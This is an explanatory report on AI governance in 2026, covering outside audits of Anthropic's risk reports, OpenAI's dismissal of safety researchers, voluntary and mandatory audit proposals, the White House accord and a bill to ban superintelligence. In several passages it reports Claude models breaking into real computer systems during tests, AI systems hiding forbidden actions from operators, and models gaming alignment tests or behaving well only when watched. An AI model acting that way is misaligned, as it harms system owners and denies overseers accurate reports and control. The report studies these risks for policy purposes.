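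METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave much less weight to the other two lines of defence, the models' alignment training and Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

There is good reason to give a model's limited capability more weight than its good behaviour, which is harder to interpret. When a model repeatedly fails at long, difficult tasks, that is fairly direct evidence that it couldn't carry out a long, difficult plot, unless it is failing on purpose. But this protection disappears as models improve, and Anthropic itself listed as a limitation of its assessment that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Agreement that today's risk is low therefore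 gives little assurance about the next model.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The audit was useful because METR could correct readers' overconfidence in the monitoring without publishing the examples, although readers still have to trust METR's judgement of them.

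In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Part of that evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to address such problems.

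More access made a difference. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the August report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research by July 15. This matters because a developer that doesn't notice it has crossed a threshold won't take the precautions it promised at that point. The terms of the review were also better. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

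Preparing for an outside review can itself expose a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in a set of transcripts its search had missed.

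The fourth break-in happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The delay did not lead to disaster with these models, but a system able to cause extinction might need far less time. The case supports using outside review to find such incidents, but it also suggests that the detection figure should depend on how quickly auditors need to find them.

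### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on staff who will talk to them. All the audits that Brundage and colleagues consider practical today include interviews, and they also draw a lesson from aviation that people who report safety problems need protection from retaliation. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them said the company's complaint concerned his contact with METR.

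The news was public by October 2, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information With Outside* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on October 9 and called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not explain in detail what they had done.

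Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

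Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been authorised to talk to METR and still have passed on something that OpenAI's policies forbade, or OpenAI may have applied those policies more strictly because it disliked what METR learned. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the investigation's findings and the messages. A company does have legitimate secrets, and theft of its models could itself be dangerous.

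The effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had already discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may say less to an auditor. An audit agreement could address this by specifying the limits in writing and letting someone other than the employer judge alleged breaches. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the developer would have to agree to those terms.

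### Objections to relying on volunteers

In October 2023, before these audits, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in *Taking control* that voluntary commitments by AI companies would be an inappropriate and insufficient response to extinction risk. Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence. He and Wasil proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any AI system, and wanted developers to present evidence that extinction risk was acceptably low before they ran dangerous experiments.

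Defenders of voluntary audits can reply that somebody has to work out how to do them before a legislature can sensibly require them. Brundage and colleagues argue similarly that early norms about access and disclosure can shape what later regulation requires. METR's experience supports this to some extent, since the terms of its November review were better than those of its October review. But the reply justifies voluntary audits as preparation for compulsory ones, so it doesn't answer Miotti and Wasil if companies remain free to stop when the audits become inconvenient, or if legislators treat voluntary audits as a reason to do nothing.

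Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has criticised audits that come without the power to change a company's behaviour. Companies have sometimes made changes without being forced to. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But companies have an obvious interest in fixing flaws that would embarrass them later, and a repair usually costs much less than abandoning a model. Bogen's criticism is strongest when auditors conclude that no repair would be enough.

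In September 2026, Anthropic offered to admit embedded evaluators, possibly from METR. SE Gyges (2026), a writer and harsher critic, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence and staff for the task, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR itself had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules accountants follow.

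METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that these ties haven't made it uncritical. Yet in all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also accepted the conclusion that risk was low. That is most likely because the risk was low, but friendship could have influenced a close judgement. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because access lets METR examine more but the company still decides what to do about the findings.

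### The case for compulsory audits before deployment

A law could address several of these weaknesses by covering companies that would never volunteer, preventing developers from vetoing reports and giving a public authority the power to stop a system. It could also help careful developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to risks from the others. Other industries have moved from voluntary to mandatory checks, though often after people had died. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine after a preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

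When such an audit happens matters more for AI than for medicines. A drug can't do much harm while it is still in the factory, but all four of Claude's break-ins happened during testing. The January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and an audit just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. Compulsory audits would need to begin before a developer lets a powerful model act inside the company, and perhaps during training. Brundage and colleagues include internal use in their design for this reason.

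Auditors with legal authority would still face the problem of detection. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet ready for the verification and auditing being discussed. There is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could check. Even a good score on an alignment test may result from reward-seeking. If legislators required audits now, auditors might check only whether companies had filled in the right documents.

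The strength of Cotra's objection depends on what a law requires when the evidence is inconclusive. If auditors have to find a danger before anyone can halt a system, any dangerous system they fail to detect can go ahead. A law could instead put the burden of proof on developers, as Miotti and Wasil wanted, and forbid them to proceed until auditors are satisfied that the system is safe. Under such a rule, METR's finding that Anthropic's report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment might have stopped the models, even though METR thought the risk was low.

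Suppose, using invented numbers, that auditors under this rule would wrongly approve a dangerous system 5% of the time, and a developer would evade the rule another 5% of the time. The rule would then stop 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of dangerous systems, compared with 51% when auditors had to find the danger first. But if the available methods could establish the safety of only three in ten safe systems, the rule would also hold back the other seven, perhaps for years. An audit with that standard might well be strict enough for people who fear extinction, but companies would experience it as close to a pause, and it would be hard to present as a modest request.

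## The AI companies' proposals to slow down, September to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, leaders of frontier developers began asking for limits on their own work, and some of their proposals came close to that standard. They had reason to doubt what one company could achieve alone. Anthropic had already loosened its safety policy by June. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the change by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

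### The employees' statement and a resignation

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

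The employees wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A slowdown is hardly possible at present, because a company that kept a promise to go slowly would lose ground to any competitor that secretly broke the same promise. Fortune (2026) explained that the tools for a slowdown would have to verify that it was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

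Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally and that people had to coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only internationally and warned that doing it badly could make things worse. Readers can't tell from a signature alone whether the person wanted a slowdown in July or only the option of one later.

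On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later. He gave other reasons for his change of mind, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the resignation prompted it.

### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared this process could outrun people's ability to control it. The break-in at Hugging Face also worried him. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far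 short of extinction, though he expected the possible damage to keep growing.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause. The models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would not have learned much by studying them for longer. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were well worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is still the gradualist position, except that he now thinks step-by-step research needs more time than the race allows.

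Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

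Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei considered it the key to verifying any promise to go slowly, and pointed out that bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The second step needs government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Amodei probably had competition law in mind, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

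Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Some outsiders had already stopped believing such appeals. When Anthropic raised the idea of slowing down earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

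### The accord signed at the White House

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

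The accord is two pages long and sets out four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they break into systems without permission. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

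These are sensible subjects for an audit, and the accord gets more companies to accept one. But it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a dangerous system, because the final layer is a committee of the developer's own board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded to this kind of self-policing by saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm.

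The signatories first set deadlines on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract with an auditor, and nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish.

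The signatories also did not settle who would check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's treatment of independent assessment a giant loophole. The problem is real, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and she would gain from a stricter rule about who may carry them out.

Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. By December 2, Congress had not passed the bipartisan FRONTIER Act or any other new AI law.

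### What Amodei wants in law

Anthropic had called for some legal requirements before the accord. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei (2026) went considerably further on November 30, outlining a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

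Each measure would address a different way a developer could go wrong. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. This is meant to catch a model that is dangerous while still inside the company, as Claude was when it broke into real systems during tests. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.

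A developer's own assessment may be careless or self-serving, so government agencies or licensed outside bodies would also test the models. Because these tests can miss a company's failure to follow the safety practices it describes, embedded evaluators would judge whether those practices were adequate and check that they worked as described.

The 60- to 90-day waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. During it, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wanted to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a process in which models build their successors without any human understanding. The wait would give people some time to find a new model's faults before using it to develop the next one.

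None of these measures would stop a company from carrying on despite a known danger, so Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He said the decision should follow a well-defined process, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary of the essay, describes a further rule. Once a model reached a capability threshold, the developer could not train it further or deploy it without a matching improvement in safety and security.

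The threshold rule puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the government can use the power to block only if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but expects contested judgement calls whenever it blocks a model. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could presumably measure more easily than a model's danger.

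### Anthropic's own delays

Amodei also announced several voluntary steps by Anthropic. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research into more capable models, though it could still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident caused the delay.

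Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff were moving from capabilities work to safety and security, after dozens had already moved. Parekh notes that Amodei described the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

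Anthropic gave something up to take these steps, which makes them better evidence of its sincerity than an essay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests the effect on when dangerous AI arrives would be much smaller. The table gives his median estimates of the delay, all highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
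|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company that starts training six weeks late may lose customers to a competitor, but its researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the next model may be nearly as advanced as it would have been. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. But his estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, and a developer might try to avoid it by advancing in many small steps.

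A pause in public release protects people from misuse by customers, but a company can still use the unreleased model for research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

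Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contrasted this with the mounting criticism of the company from people who work on AI safety. The criticism goes back to Anthropic's founding strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top": Anthropic would build AI carefully and succeed, which would push its competitors to copy its safety practices. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a race towards them that also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

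### How far the lead over China allows a delay

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Besides the benefits of AI, which he expects to be enormous, his main reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they slowed down by more than that while Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would lose their lead, and a Chinese developer might then build the dangerous system they had held back from building.

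The lead therefore limits how long American companies can safely delay. The 60- to 90-day waiting period fits within it, at least by Lifland's estimates. But Amodei wrote in his first essay of gaining "even an extra year or two", and the largest lead he describes is a year. American companies could safely gain that much time only if Chinese developers slowed down too. To bring this about, Amodei wants stricter controls on exports to China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips, and he wants the United States to pursue an agreement on safety. These two aims may conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate with a country trying to hold it back, although it might agree to more if it expected to lose the race.

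Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and he criticises Amodei for saying little about international coordination in the second essay. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback limits the plan's risk, but the pause would still use up some of the lead, and officials would have to recognise in time that the talks had failed.

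Like Amodei's third step, a pause depends on whether each country can verify what the other is doing. The employees' request in July was modest but important, because a long slowdown will probably fail without the tools they asked for, whether governments call it pacing or a pause.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. VandeHei and Allen quote Altman and Brockman's worry that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goes further than the usual case for alignment research, since it implies that humans could lose control even if alignment succeeds. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how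 much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

An agreed limit needs a unit of measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity on the passage is

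(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no company's model could go below until the company had demonstrated its safeguards.

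Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that an outsider could check on a text the developer had never seen. Companies have also found that it falls fairly smoothly as they train larger models, so they could tell in advance when they were approaching a limit. But someone would still have to decide how far a model with a given perplexity surpasses people, and there is no obvious way to work that out from the number.

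Amodei gave OpenAI credit for the measure. Kaplan was more critical on December 4, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models might predict text equally well even if only one had learned through further training to carry out a week-long task. He also argued that companies could easily game the measure, for instance by training a model to predict the test material a little worse without making it less capable at anything else.

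Kaplan's remaining objection, the most serious for safety, is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught o3 to follow its grader, so the limit could steer developers towards the training most likely to produce reward-seeking models. Companies could reduce the problem by combining perplexity with tests of what models can do, or with a limit on the total computing power used in training. Each addition would make the agreement harder to negotiate and check, reducing the simplicity that was the main advantage of using perplexity.

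### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests, for example by writing rules that keep out new competitors. In the remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that other businesses use.

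Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a business that adapts a small model for its own use would be exempt. Sacks's objection therefore applies mainly to a new company trying to catch up, which would face the full costs just as it became a serious competitor. Legislators could reduce that burden by paying for smaller developers' audits with a levy on larger ones. Another reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That may be true, but it's a poor answer to him because a law that covered those models would impose the costs he complains about.

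Some of Amodei's proposals are also strange if he aims to protect Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, so that states could impose stricter rules, and that a company that complied with the law should remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness. An industry trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also be hardest on whichever company had just trained the most capable model.

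Self-interest could still have shaped the proposals. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each would be under less pressure to spend money on the next model, and none would fall behind the others. The rise in Anthropic's share price is consistent with that, although investors may have felt reassured that the company was less likely to cause a disaster. Even if a company wants an audit for selfish reasons, the audit can still find a dangerous model, so Sacks's objection is a better argument for writing the rules carefully than for having none.

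### Between an audit and a ban

The companies' proposals differ from one another almost as much as they differ from a ban.

| Proposal | Who could stop a developer | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Voluntary audit |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic itself | Voluntary commitment |
| Amodei's proposed law | The government | Mandatory audit, with elements of licensing |
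| Altman and Brockman's limits | Whoever enforced the agreement between companies | A ban that rises in steps |

Amodei's law would differ greatly from voluntary audits, mainly because it would include the power to block training inside a company. It would add both full coverage and legal power to stop a system, which together more than doubled the share of catastrophes that audits prevented on the invented figures used earlier. It might also improve detection, since embedded evaluators would see more than visiting auditors, but that depends on the safety tests being good enough.

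Altman and Brockman's idea resembles a ban more than their position in the industry would suggest. At any given time, no company could build AI above the current limit, and the limit would rise only after a developer had demonstrated adequate safeguards. The Statement on Superintelligence also calls for a conditional prohibition. The main difference is that the Statement lets scientists and the public decide when to lift it, whereas the companies would set the limits under Altman and Brockman's plan. The companies might well judge their own safeguards adequate too early, and the first limit could be so high that it stopped nobody for years.

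The voluntary accord, the weakest of the proposals, has advanced furthest. It had six corporate signatures 17 days after Amodei's first essay, while his proposed law and OpenAI's limits remain proposals. This is some evidence that modest measures are easier to obtain, but the president opposes new AI laws and the companies had already agreed to some outside assessment. It is little evidence of what voters or a different Congress would accept. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, which none of these companies has requested.

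## The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, six days before the companies signed the White House accord. Sanders is an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They had announced the bill on September 3 in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. There they cited break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All three companies had once promised to stop development if they could no longer keep it safe, and the sponsors accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

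### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, its text covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), set a lower threshold, covering any system that matched people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so.

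The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of these, any one of which is enough. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

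The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would affect every frontier developer. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or, if they disliked the law, end it early by filling posts quickly and approving weak rules.

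After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before it started developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifetimes and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

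The department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors also want the United States to use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Senate version, S. 5493, will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

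### Which of today's models it would ban

The list of precursor traits currently matters more than the definition of superintelligence, because a model can fit the list without exceeding people at most things. The table shows how five of the traits apply to models that existed in late 2026, under a broad and a narrow reading. Both readings are illustrative, since the department and the courts would have to decide what the words mean.

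| Trait | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Does any current model fit the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Any useful answer about dangerous germs or chemicals | Help that lets someone build a weapon they otherwise couldn't, despite the model's filters | Uncertain |
| Deceiving humans | Any false statement that someone believes | Misleading the model's own operators about something important, without being told to | Yes. Claude and other systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions |
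| Modifying itself | Editing its own instructions, memory or tools | Changing its own weights without human approval | Probably not |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Writing much of the code for the next model | Doing the research without people | Not yet |
| Hacking into computers | Being able to break in if asked | Breaking into real systems without permission | Yes. Claude and OpenAI's agents have done so |

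On the broad reading, the bill would ban nearly every general-purpose chatbot, because any of them can write a convincing lie. It would also ban possessing a small model downloaded to a laptop, and it might cover specialised tools that nobody would call superintelligent. For example, researchers at the Arc Institute in California have built models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text, and related methods could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

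The narrow reading would allow most chatbots but still ban some frontier models. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into a real system in January would probably have been illegal, even though its makers had told it it was in a simulation. A developer might be able to make such a model legal by removing the trait under the department's supervision. That would be hard to do reliably, because a model can learn to suppress a behaviour only in situations that resemble tests.

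The sponsors seem to favour a fairly broad reading of the bill. They said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw current frontier AI by the sponsors' own description. But American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who knew its model might have a listed trait but carried on would be at more risk than an ordinary user.

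### The case that only a ban is enough

Yudkowsky titled one of his posts *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The argument for that conclusion starts from the premises of his book with Soares, that nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods and that the first failure is final. If so, caution by most developers does not help much, because one careless developer is enough to cause extinction. Unlike a promise or a voluntary audit, a law can bind every company in its territory and forbid the work before the danger exists.

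In a 2023 essay in TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would track every advanced chip and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This goes far beyond what Sanders and Casar propose, but it follows from his premise that any completed superintelligence would kill everyone. If that is true, a state gains little from stopping other projects while it tolerates a secret one.

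Readers who find the premises too strong may still favour a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the question of how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. It proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades.

In late 2025, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a debate about banning superintelligence, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended a ban. Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed him. Tegmark argued that society can learn from its mistakes with cars and fires, but that some technologies are too powerful to risk even one mistake. Nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb, for example,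 even if they promise to be careful with it. He put superintelligence in the same class and saw little to gain from building it in three years if people could build it safely in 20.

Ball preferred to let companies release new technology and hold them liable for harm they caused through recklessness or gross negligence. When he said this would apply even to a superintelligence, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we’re all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability does not work for disasters on that scale and that they are a classic case for other kinds of public policy. But he did not think anyone had given persuasive evidence of how AI would cause extinction.

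Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark thought people were more than 90% likely to lose control of AI if companies could go on releasing whatever they liked. He based this partly on a calculation he made with three students, in which a leading method for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time on their most optimistic assumptions. The two estimates are for slightly different events, since people might survive a loss of control, but that explains little of such a large gap.

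### Whether a law can define the danger

Ball's main objection was that a ban based on any legal definition of superintelligence would prohibit things people want. He described a future system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences and AI research, and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not consider it inherently dangerous. AI has since made striking progress in mathematics without taking over, which somewhat supports his view that a system can be highly capable without being dangerous. The Sanders-Casar bill would probably ban the system he described on two grounds, because it would outperform people in most domains and because it would accelerate AI research.

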